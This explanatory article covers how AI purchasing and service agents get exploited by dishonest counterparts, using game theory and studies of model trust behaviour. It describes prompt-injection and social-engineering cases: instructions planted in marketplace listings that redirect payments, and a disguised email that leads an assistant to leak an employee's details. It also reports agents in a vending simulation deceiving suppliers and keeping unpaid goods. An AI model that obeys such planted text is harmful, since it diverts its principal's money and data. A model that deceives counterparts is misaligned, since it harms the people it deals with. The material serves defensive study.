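# How Cooperative AI Agents Are Exploited by Adversarial Counterparts

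## Cooperative agents and what it means to exploit them

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that acts for somebody, for example by ordering stock, paying invoices, answering messages or negotiating terms. Developers train these models to be helpful and accommodating, but an agent in a market or an inbox deals mostly with people other than the one it works for, and some of them are dishonest. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (November 2026), millions of Americans already have agents make purchases for them, and those agents often cannot tell a fake shop from the real one it copies.

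Suppose an agent that buys snacks for a small vending company writes to several wholesalers. One that it has never dealt with offers a good price but wants full payment now for delivery next week. The company is the agent's principal, the party whose interests the agent should serve. The wholesaler is the counterpart, the person, firm or other agent on the other side of the dealing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same three parties and compares the agent to a customer-service clerk who acts for an employer while outsiders keep making claims that may be false.

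Something similar happened in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a year. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, did poorly. According to a February 2026 Futurism report, Andon Labs blamed this mostly on the model trusting its environment and suppliers too much, and cited an occasion when it paid a supplier before it had an order specification.

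### Four reasons to pay

Suppose the agent in the example pays. At least four different dispositions could explain the payment, and people tend to conflate them by using words like "trusting" or "naive".

The agent may have been generous, meaning that it gave without expecting a return. The wholesaler mentions a cash shortage, and the agent sends the money, perhaps with some extra. Nobody has to lie for this to work. Generosity would be a virtue in a person spending their own money, but the agent is spending the principal's. In February 2026, a bot named Lobstar Wilde sent a user 52.439 million of its LOBSTAR tokens, soon worth $440,000. ForkLog reported one onlooker's guess that the bot had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana network), and had misread a raw number. Over the next few hours, the bot kept setting strangers tasks such as writing a poem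 or throwing a stone into a river, and paid some of them $500 in tokens. The bot ordinarily gave things away, so if the guess is right, only the size of the first gift was a mistake.

Trust, by contrast, is "voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about another agent", as Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) describe it in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. A trusting buyer accepts that the wholesaler may never ship, but pays anyway because the price is good and most wholesalers deliver. This can be sensible, but it is a mistake if the buyer misjudges the odds or stakes more than they justify.

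A credulous agent accepts unverified claims as true. The wholesaler's message mentions twenty years in the trade and some well-known customers, and the agent treats this as fact. It may then weigh the risk carefully but with bad numbers. The shopping agents in the CBS News report have a more extreme version of this problem, because an agent that mistakes a copied shop for the original sees no risk to weigh.

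Finally, compliance is doing what someone asks because they asked. The agent reads that payment is due today and pays today, without estimating how honest the wholesaler is. Complying with the principal's wishes is most of the agent's job, but it is a mistake to comply with the counterpart's in the same way.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Looking up the wholesaler in a company register helps a credulous agent but not a generous one, and a better estimate of the odds does not help an agent that pays whoever sends an invoice.

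### Two games

Economists strip such dealings down to small games with fixed payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma both sides choose at the same moment, as if the agent posted the money and the wholesaler posted the goods on the same day, neither able to check on the other. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, use these payoffs (the buyer's comes first in each cell):

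| | Wholesaler ships | Wholesaler withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Buyer withholds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the wholesaler does, the buyer gets one unit more by withholding payment: 3 instead of 2 if the wholesaler ships the goods, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. In game theory, withholding strictly dominates paying. The wholesaler faces the same payoffs, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. If the buyer always pays, a self-interested wholesaler will keep the goods, taking 3 and leaving the buyer with nothing. Even a buyer certain that the wholesaler will ship does better in a single round by withholding. Repeated dealing changes this, because a cheat then has future business to lose. All six recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected throughout in one-shot games, so training for helpfulness evidently does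 not make a model easy to exploit in every setting.

Prepayment has a different structure, because the wholesaler acts after the money has arrived. That makes it a trust game, in which one player takes a risk and the other then decides whether to honour it. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of the laboratory work, give the payoffs of an early version by the economist David Kreps:

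| | Buyer | Wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, wholesaler ships | 10 | 10 |
| Buyer pays, wholesaler keeps the money | −5 | 15 |

A wholesaler that cares only about its own payoff keeps the money, and a buyer that foresees this never pays, so both stay at 0. If the wholesaler is honest, though, the buyer should pay, because it gets 10 instead of 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where no belief about the other side could justify cooperating in a single round, the right choice here depends entirely on how likely the other side is to be honest. Cheating adds 5 to the wholesaler's payoff but takes 15 off the buyer's.

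Most laboratory experiments use a later version in which players choose how much to send. The first player has $10 and sends any part of it, the experimenter triples the transfer, and the second player returns as much or as little as they like. Researchers have used the amount sent as a measure of trust, but it overstates trust because some people will give money away when the recipient gets three times as much. In an experiment by Cox, described by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, the second player could not return anything. People still sent $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the ordinary game, so about three-fifths of the apparent trust could be generosity. In a comparison by Chaudhuri and Gangadharan, the figures were about $1.35 and $4.33, which puts the share at under a third. An AI agent's transfers in such a game are just as ambiguous without a control of this kind.

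### Exploitation, bad bargains and bad luck

The sociologist James Coleman identified four features of a trust situation, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi adopt. The first party chooses freely to trust, and time passes before the second party acts. The second party can honour or abuse the trust only because the first party extended it. If the second party abuses it, the first party ends up worse off than if it had never trusted.

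That last condition provides a baseline for defining exploitation. A counterpart exploits an agent when it gains from the agent's cooperation and leaves the principal worse off than a safe alternative would have. In the example, the safe alternative might be to buy from the wholesaler the company has used for years, which charges more but accepts payment on delivery, or to keep the money.

Exploitation is measured against the company's safe alternative rather than the best deal available, because otherwise nearly every purchase would count, since some seller would usually have taken a dollar less. Suppose the safe alternative is the old wholesaler, which charges $100 a case. An agent that pays the new one $95, when a little persistence would have brought the price down to $80, has bargained badly, but the company still saves $5 a case. If the agent pays $110 for the same goods on the same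 terms, the company loses $10 a case compared with its safe alternative, and the counterpart gains that $10.

An agent can also lose money through bad luck. The new wholesaler might take the payment in good faith and go bankrupt before shipping. Andon Labs' simulation includes dishonest suppliers, but trusted ones can also go out of business. The company loses the same amount either way, but nobody chose the bankruptcy loss in order to profit from it, and a buying policy that occasionally leads to such losses may still be a good one. A single lost payment therefore does not prove that someone exploited the agent or that the agent was foolish to pay. Judging the decision requires knowing the odds and the stakes at the time.

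### The break-even rule

Write C for the principal's payoff if the counterpart honours the trust, B for the payoff if the counterpart betrays it, and S for the payoff from the safe option, where C is larger than S and S is larger than B. Let p be the chance that the counterpart behaves honestly. Trusting then yields, on average,

pC + (1 − p)B.

This exceeds S when p(C − B) exceeds S − B, so trust pays when

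p > (S − B) / (C − B).

Suppose the vending company has $500. Measured in hundreds of dollars, keeping the money gives S = 5. Paying an honest wholesaler gives C = 10, because the goods will sell for $1,000, and paying a dishonest one leaves the company with B = 0. The threshold is 5/10, so the agent should pay if the wholesaler is more likely than not to be honest. That condition is easy to meet in an ordinary market.

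Suppose the wholesaler also asks for authority to draw on the company's credit line, so that a dishonest one could leave the company $9,000 in debt. B falls to −90, nothing else changes, and the threshold rises to 95/100. An agent 90 per cent sure of the wholesaler was right to pay in the first case. In this case, going ahead gives an average result of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, while doing nothing keeps 5. Only the worst outcome has become worse, and an agent that considers only how reliable the counterpart seems will miss that change.

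In Kreps's game the threshold is one third. In the tripled-transfer game the sender breaks even when the other player returns one third of the tripled money. Human players return 0.372 of it on average, according to the meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues use as their human baseline, so a sender who hands over $10 can expect about $11.16 back. A modest fall in honesty would eliminate that $1.16 gain.

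The rule is based on average money, so it suits a principal who can absorb the loss. It also treats a dollar lost to a cheat like a dollar lost to chance, whereas people demand better odds when another person might betray them. Setting the bar too high is also expensive. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suspected its simulated suppliers of being fake, placed only small orders, missed the wholesale prices and finished twelfth.

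### Why the odds do not stay put

Here p should be the share of honest wholesalers among those who approach this particular agent. That share is likely to be lower than in the trade as a whole, because dishonest wholesalers have good reason to seek out a buyer known to pay in advance. Economists call this problem adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most likely to claim are often the most eager to buy a policy.

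Suppose 95 of every 100 wholesalers are honest, but each dishonest one sends prepaying agents twenty times as many offers as an honest one does. The agent then receives 100 dishonest offers for every 95 honest ones, and the chance that any given offer is honest falls to 95/195, or about 49 per cent. That is just under the threshold in the mild version of the example, where only the $500 is at stake. The share of wholesalers who are honest hasn't changed, but the agent's reputation has drawn more offers from the dishonest ones.

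Counterparts can also adjust their honesty to the partner they are dealing with. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a paper on marketplace design, cites earlier studies in which language-model agents deceive a counterpart when they are under pressure, and track its trust and exploit it. The exploiter may also be an AI agent assigned to legitimate work. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models in the title deceived their suppliers while running what were supposed to be ordinary vending businesses, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

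Many thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a trick that works on one will probably work on many of the others, whereas a trick that fools one purchasing clerk may well fail on the next. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft where agents order meals and hire contractors for customers, some businesses put false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of these. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, the planted instructions often redirected every payment to the cheating business. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but the more important finding is that susceptibility depended on the model. An attacker can test tricks on a private copy until one works, then use it on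 everyone whose agent runs on that model. Past experience is therefore a poor guide to p, since it can be excellent until someone finds such a trick.

### False reasons and false instructions

The dishonest wholesaler has two ways to get at the money. One is social engineering, which means using deception and pressure to manipulate someone into a harmful action, without breaking into any system. The wholesaler gives the agent false reasons to act, such as that the stock is nearly gone or that a competitor has already paid. These claims exploit the agent's credulity and trust, while a hard-luck story exploits its generosity. The other way is prompt injection, which means planting text disguised as an instruction in something the agent reads. For example, a paragraph in the wholesaler's catalogue might be presented as the vending company's own purchasing policy. This exploits the agent's compliance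 by deceiving it about who is giving the instructions, and it can work regardless of what the agent believes about the wholesaler.

In practice, prompt injection and social engineering overlap. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) documents 33 structural vulnerabilities across three commercial platforms. It describes a payment service whose listing contained a fake compliance note. The note combined an instruction about where to send money with a legitimate-sounding reason for it. Several widely used commercial models sent the user's payment to the attacker, and the transaction records looked normal. Other models, including Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku, refused.

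Attackers mix the two because bare instructions no longer work as well. OpenAI recounts that early injections could be as crude as a command edited into a Wikipedia page, and models often obeyed. As models became less vulnerable, attackers began placing the command in a plausible setting. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such email to OpenAI, which read like a routine follow-up between colleagues and assured the assistant that it had authority to pass on an employee's details. In tests where the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. Filters that scan incoming text for attacks usually miss such messages, because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context that would expose it.

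OpenAI had already said in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, called the comparison misleading, and the two do differ. A forged memo from the boss can fool a human clerk, but the clerk is unlikely to mistake a line in a supplier's catalogue for the boss's instructions. A language model receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream, and relies largely on its training to tell them apart. Better engineering may well reduce this weakness, which is peculiar to these systems, but it would not solve the vending company's problem. An agent that never mistook a catalogue for an order from its principal would still have to work out whether the snacks offered by an unknown wholesaler exist.

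## How trusting current AI agents are

The language model an agent runs on partly determines how readily the agent pays an unknown wholesaler. Researchers have mostly measured this readiness with the tripled-transfer trust game, by recording how much of its $10 a model sends.

### The first measurements

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, gave the game to GPT-4 and some weaker models, all since replaced. Each model played 53 invented characters with names, ages and jobs. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average, and $6.30 when the recipient could not return anything. The people in Cox's experiment had sent about $6.00 and $3.60 respectively. The prospect of getting money back therefore added about $2.40 to what people sent and 60 cents to what GPT-4 sent. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity much as people do.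 Both sent more when they could get money back, but most of what GPT-4 sent looks like generosity.

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, dropped the invented characters and compared single rounds with repeated play. They tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard in the winter of 2023–24, so these are old models too. In a single round, all three sent about half their points, much like the human players. Over six rounds with the same partner, people sent more and adjusted to the partner's conduct. When a partner returned ten percentage points more, people sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely changed the amount they sent, and Claude sent about two points less.

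A sender like that is easy to exploit, because a partner can keep everything without receiving less in later rounds. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because each model played against itself and the amounts varied little from round to round, leaving senders little to react to.

Tewolde and colleagues also cite a study by Fontana and others in which earlier models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and less inclined to retaliate. That description no longer fits models in general. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, where they did as well as or better than tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move. They also detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, although people adapted better. *Large language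 models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that how cooperative a model is depends on who made it and when.

### One word in the prompt

*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) had models play ten rounds as the sender against a simple program that always returned the same share of the tripled transfer, either nothing, half or all of it. The prompts differed only in whether they called the model a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant. The table shows the average amount OpenAI's o3-mini held after ten rounds, converted from the study's scores.

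| o3-mini's description | Partner returns nothing | Partner returns half | Partner returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximizing | $100 | $100 | $120 |
| Helpful | $92 | $147 | $288 |
| Risk-seeking | $0 | $150 | $300 |

A sender that never sends anything keeps $10 a round and finishes with $100. The profit-maximizing o3-mini did roughly that with every partner, so it made less profit than the helpful version whenever the partner gave anything back. o1-mini behaved almost identically. DeepSeek-R1, given the same profit-maximizing description, tried sending money early on and adjusted to what came back. It finished with about $135 against the partner that returned half and $225 against the one that returned everything, and lost only $7 to the one that returned nothing.

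Li and colleagues describe this as a collapse of trust in the newer GPT models and attribute it to short-sightedness. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In one transcript, o3-mini analysed a "one-shot game", although the prompt had announced ten rounds with the same partner. In a later round, it cited the fact that nothing had been sent or returned as a reason to keep sending nothing. But a model that sends nothing can't learn whether its partner would return anything.

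The left-hand column matters more for exploitation. The risk-seeking o3-mini gave its full $10 ten times in a row to a program that never returned any money. The helpful o3-mini lost only $8 to the same program, so telling a model to be helpful doesn't necessarily make it easy to exploit. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the comparison, lost $36 with the helpful description.

### What models expect from strangers

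The amount a model sends depends on its generosity, its willingness to take risks and how much it expects the other player to return. Yan and colleagues isolated that expectation in 20 models. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what share of a new transfer the recipient would return. They then used the answer to generate five new exchanges, showed the model only those and asked again, repeating this 30 times. Because five exchanges provide little evidence, the model's prior expectations gradually come to determine its answers, and sequences of answers that start from very different shares converge on the same one.

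GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to what people return. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast, both newer, predicted lower returns. People return barely enough to make sending the $10 worthwhile, so a fairly small drop in the predicted return makes keeping it look better. The method measures only beliefs about returns, and a model could predict a low return but still send the money, as GPT-4 did when its recipient could return nothing.

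Yan and colleagues also varied the description of the sender, and GPT-4.1's predictions depended far more on the sender's kindness than on their competence. By their fitted estimates, a sender with neither quality would get back 18 per cent of the tripled money. Competence alone raised that to 20 per cent, kindness alone to about 35, and both together to about 45. These are predictions of how a recipient would treat the sender, but they suggest that senders who seem kind get more money back, and a dishonest counterpart can seem kind at no cost.

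### Guarded in games, trusting at work

Newer models often seem guarded in laboratory experiments. Some send the other player nothing when told to maximise profit, some expect strangers to behave worse than people actually do, and the six that Tewolde and colleagues tested all defected in one-shot dilemmas. But GPT-5.1, from the same generation, did badly in the vending simulation largely because it trusted its suppliers too much, and some of the shopping agents in Microsoft's simulated market sent every payment to a cheat. At least four differences between the laboratory experiments and these simulated jobs could explain the contrast.

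The instruction matters. Changing one word moved o3-mini from sending almost nothing to sending everything. In the experiment by Ou and colleagues, asking a model to play a selfish or an unselfish person changed the amounts two to two and a half times as much as switching models did. A service agent's instruction is usually closer to "helpful assistant" than to "rational player". But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification even when it was running a vending business and was supposed to make money.

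Reasoning matters as well, though less consistently. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas each, they counted these cooperative choices:

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
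| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

They also made GPT-4o reason at greater length in a public goods game, where players choose whether to pay into a shared pot. Cooperation fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent when the model worked through 15 steps. This is good evidence that reasoning can cause defection, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation in such games. But DeepSeek-V3 defected without extended reasoning, and Claude cooperated while using it, so extended reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for defection. A list of steps can also push a model towards an answer. In one GPT-4o trial, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

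Perhaps the models recognise these games and recall the solutions, which an agent reading a wholesaler's email could not do. Many textbooks include the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game with their solutions. o3-mini reasoned about dominant strategies as if a ten-round game had only one round, which seems like a remembered answer. Recognition can also make a model more trusting. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 recalled that senders in trust experiments often send about half and that returns often exceed one third, and on that basis it sent the full $10.

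Transcripts are weak evidence of what drives a model's choice, so a proper test has to change the game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a test that alters the payoffs so that the game's best-known strategy is no longer the best choice. In the altered dilemma, for example, cooperation always earns a higher payoff than defection. A model that switches to cooperation is responding to the payoffs, while one that keeps defecting is repeating the familiar answer.

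Finally, cooperation may depend on whether a game is presented as a story or as a table of payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 490 prisoner's dilemmas written as realistic situations. In one, a defence minister asks whether to commit to limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The rate of cooperation in these stories depended heavily on the model: 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus, 79 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5.1, 9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. No model cooperated in the abstract one-shot games that Tewolde and colleagues used. The two studies used different prompts and different sets of models, so the contrast only suggests that models cooperate more when the game is told as a story.

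Cobben and colleagues count cooperation as the right answer because it is best for the two sides together. But the question comes from the minister, whose country ends up worst off if it chooses "limit" and the rival secretly accelerates. Claude's answer is admirable if the rival is honest, but it also shows the cooperative disposition that a dishonest rival hopes to meet.

All four explanations have some support, but they only cover what a model does once it knows the rules and payoffs. In a game, the experimenter supplies these truthfully, so the sender knows that the transfer triples and that the recipient is free to keep it. The vending company's agent has to learn the equivalent facts from the wholesaler, who may be lying about whether the goods exist. A game can therefore measure generosity and willingness to take a known risk, but it barely tests credulity. It also barely tests compliance,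 since the other player usually can't ask for anything. On this reading, much of the apparent conflict goes away, because a model can be stingy in the trust game and still believe a forged invoice.

### Where the accommodating behaviour comes from

Nobody programmed these models to send half their money to strangers, so the tendency must come from training, and there are three plausible routes.

One explanation is that models learn this behaviour from human text. Language models are first trained to predict what people write, and people often write about fairness and returning favours. In a single round, the models' transfers match those of humans, which fits this explanation, as does DeepSeek-R1's recall of the experimental literature. But imitation doesn't explain everything, because the models that Ou and colleagues tested gave back 23 to 32 per cent of what they could in a single round,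 compared with 17 per cent for human players.

Training on human approval could explain the excess. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, which can also make them sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a model make small talk before one asked the other how much it trusted its partner. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 reported much more trust after three exchanges. The researchers hypothesize that sycophancy is the cause. Their set-up also shows how a habit learned with users could carry over to counterparts. The model received its partner's messages where the user's messages normally go, and approval training teaches a model to please the user. Many agents may receive a supplier's email in a form that is harder to mistake for a user's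 message, so this explanation may not apply to all of them.

The remaining possibility is that models learn to make sense of whatever they receive. People send assistants vague, incomplete and oddly worded requests, and to answer usefully, a model has to guess what they mean and fill in what is missing. This helps hurried users, but with a dishonest wholesaler it may lead the agent to supply an innocent explanation for a missing address or a changed bank account. This is conjecture, and although it fits GPT-5.1's early payment, carelessness could also explain it.

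The experiments so far establish less than this. They show that instructions, reasoning and wording change how cooperative a model is. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a circuit, a group of connected parts within a finished model's network, that suppresses the choice game theory prescribes. The prompts in that study told the models to maximise their own payoff, so the cooperation did not come from the instruction. But finding the circuit does not show which stage of training produced it. Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after approval training, with the same counterparts and prompts, to find out. The trust-game studies described here all used finished models.

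### From ten imaginary dollars to a real invoice

No real money was at stake in these games, but larger imaginary sums do change behaviour somewhat. Buyl and colleagues offered three models budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. One model invested 58 per cent of the smallest budget and 33 per cent of the largest, while another invested 75 per cent of both. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff by the same number shifted cooperation in five commercial models, although in theory the game stays the same. Some extra caution with large sums is sensible for a company that could not absorb the loss, but it means that nobody can infer how an agent will handle a $50,000 order from how it handles $10.

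Wording is a bigger obstacle. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven games, with identical payoffs but different stories and styles. They fitted a simple formula to a model's choices in some versions, then compared how well it predicted choices in another version with how well a formula fitted directly to that version did. On their scale, 0 means that the two formulas are interchangeable and 1 is the largest possible gap. Choices between lotteries scored 0.05 on average, and the trust game scored 0.53, level with the worst of the seven. The main comparison used small or fairly old models. DeepSeek-R1 did well on the three games it played, which did not include the trust game. If behaviour in one version of the trust game is such a poor guide to behaviour in another, it is likely to be a worse guide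 to an exchange of emails about snacks.

Games can still expose gross failures with little effort. If a model keeps sending money to a program that has never returned any, a company has good reason not to give it a bank account. Passing the same test is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the program doesn't lie, flatter or make excuses for late payments.

In the study by Buyl and colleagues, friendly small talk had opposite effects on DeepSeek-V3 in two tests. It led the model to invest less with its partner when the stakes were high, which looks like healthy suspicion. But it also made the model markedly easier to argue out of its answers to factual questions, even though the arguments were word for word the same with and without small talk. A company that had tested only the investments would have concluded that small talk makes this model more cautious.

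## Repeated dealings: unconditional cooperation and reciprocity

Most companies buy from the same suppliers repeatedly, so an agent that is cheated this week can respond next week. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma show how much that response is worth. As before, the buyer and the wholesaler get 2 each if both perform and 1 each if both withhold. If only one performs, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose the wholesaler never ships.

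| Buyer's rule | Buyer's total | Wholesaler's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 12 |
| Never pay | 10 | 10 |

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Here it loses the first round, 0 to 3, and then withholds payment for nine rounds in which both sides get 1, so it finishes with 9. The buyer could safely get 10 by never paying. Compared with that, unconditional cooperation leaves the principal worse off by 10 and tit-for-tat by 1.

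By risking that one unit, the buyer gets a chance at steady trade. If the wholesaler also plays tit-for-tat, the buyer makes 20 over the ten rounds, whereas a buyer that never pays makes 12. If the wholesaler reciprocates with probability q and otherwise never ships, tit-for-tat averages 20q + 9(1 − q) and never paying averages 12q + 10(1 − q). Tit-for-tat therefore does better when q exceeds 1/9, so opening cooperatively is the better choice even if seven wholesalers in eight never ship.

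Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against entrants who had seen the results of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that enthusiasm has cooled since, partly because tit-for-tat finished fourteenth out of fifty when other researchers closely replicated the tournament in the 2000s. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. Tit-for-tat is still the simplest rule for trading with honest partners while losing little to cheats.

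### How long the relationship has to last

A wholesaler that never ships is easy to analyse but not very bright. A cleverer one works out whether cheating pays. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the two sides will deal again, and that the buyer plays tit-for-tat. A wholesaler that always ships can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A wholesaler that never ships gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Shipping is better when 2 > 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ > 1/2.

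The wholesaler could also cheat once and then make amends. It gains 1 now, but in the next round it has to ship to a buyer that is withholding payment, so it gets 0 instead of 2. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off if 2δ > 1, which gives the same threshold of δ = 1/2. At that value a relationship lasts only two rounds on average, so even a fairly short expected relationship is enough to keep a self-interested wholesaler honest. A larger gain from cheating raises the threshold, to 0.75 if cheating brings 3.5 instead of 3.

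The calculation fails if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in round ten of ten, so a self-interested player cheats there. Round nine then has no influence on round ten, so the same player cheats in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely behave like this except near the end, and models vary. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports games in which the prompt said there would be ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people.

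The paper describes Claude's kind of cooperation as robust to endgame exploitation. This is true for Claude's partner, but while the last round is less risky for the partner, it is riskier for Claude's principal. A partner that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro will get a payoff of 3 in that round and leave the principal with 0.

### Mistakes, excuses and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat retaliates against accidents, such as a stuck payment or a lost parcel, as if they were deliberate. Suppose both sides play it and a delivery goes missing in round five. The buyer withholds payment in round six while the wholesaler ships. The wholesaler then withholds goods in round seven while the buyer pays. They keep alternating, each getting 3 one round and 0 the next, until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves both withholding. However rare the accidents are, over a long enough relationship each side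 averages 1.5 per round, the same as if both decided every move by coin toss.

Generous tit-for-tat shortens these feuds by overlooking a defection with probability g. A feud lasts about ten rounds on average when g = 0.1 and about two when g = 0.5, so more forgiveness is better between honest partners. But a partner who expects forgiveness has less reason to cooperate. In a long relationship, a partner who always defects gets 3 when the generous player forgives and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2g. Mutual cooperation brings 2, so always defecting earns more if g is above 0.5. Molander's general formula, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets the same limit for these payoffs.

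If the relationship may end, the limit is lower. Cheating once gains 1 now and costs 2(1 − g) in the next round, if there is one, so the buyer has to keep

g < 1 − 1/(2δ).

At δ = 0.8 that allows a g of 0.375, and at δ = 0.5 it allows no forgiveness at all.

"Safe" here means only that forgiveness doesn't make cheating profitable for someone who calculates. A stubborn cheat still benefits from forgiveness. Over ten rounds against a wholesaler that never ships, a buyer with g = 0.5 makes 4.5 on average and the wholesaler makes 21. With g = 0.1, the buyer averages 8.1 and the wholesaler 13.8.

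Some current models forgive far less than this in plain games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84 and 0.3 per cent of the time. These two models seem more likely to get stuck in mutual defection than to forgive too much. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case. Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22 per cent) than after cooperation (14 per cent), so its partner got more cooperation from it by defecting.

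In those games, the agent is told whether each move was cooperation or defection. But a real wholesaler that has kept the money will say that the courier lost the parcel, and the agent has to decide whether round five was an accident. An agent that believes every excuse in effect sets g to 1. It may follow tit-for-tat and still pay every time, because it never concludes that anyone has cheated it.

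### Extortion

A tit-for-tat player earns about as much as its partner over a long game. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that take a larger share while still making it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate. They belong to a family called zero-determinant strategies, each of which fixes a linear relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat also belongs to this family because it makes the two averages equal.

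An extortionate version is easy to build with the payoffs used here. The wholesaler never ships after a round in which the buyer withheld payment, and ships four times out of five after a round in which the buyer paid. In this game, performing always costs the side that does it 1 and gives the other side 2. If the buyer pays in a share y of all rounds, the wholesaler ships in a share 0.8y, and the averages are

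- buyer: 1 − y + 2(0.8y) = 1 + 0.6y
- wholesaler: 1 − 0.8y + 2y = 1 + 1.2y

Whatever the buyer does, the wholesaler's gain over the no-trade payoff of 1 is twice the buyer's. The buyer does best by paying every time, which earns it 1.6 and the wholesaler 2.2. An agent that learns by trial and error to maximise its own payoff will therefore tend to settle into being exploited.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the buyer's safe alternative. If the buyer could otherwise only keep its money, it has accepted poor terms but is still 0.6 a round better off. If an honest wholesaler was available, the buyer earns 0.4 a round less than it would have with the wholesaler. The extortioner must also ship more than half the time after being paid, or the buyer does better by stopping.

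People often refuse to go along with extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a program that was either extortionate or generous, without being told it was a program. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but over 18 per cent less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated with the extortionate programs only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the generous ones. Students lost money by withholding cooperation, but a strongly extortionate program lost about 2.6 times as much.

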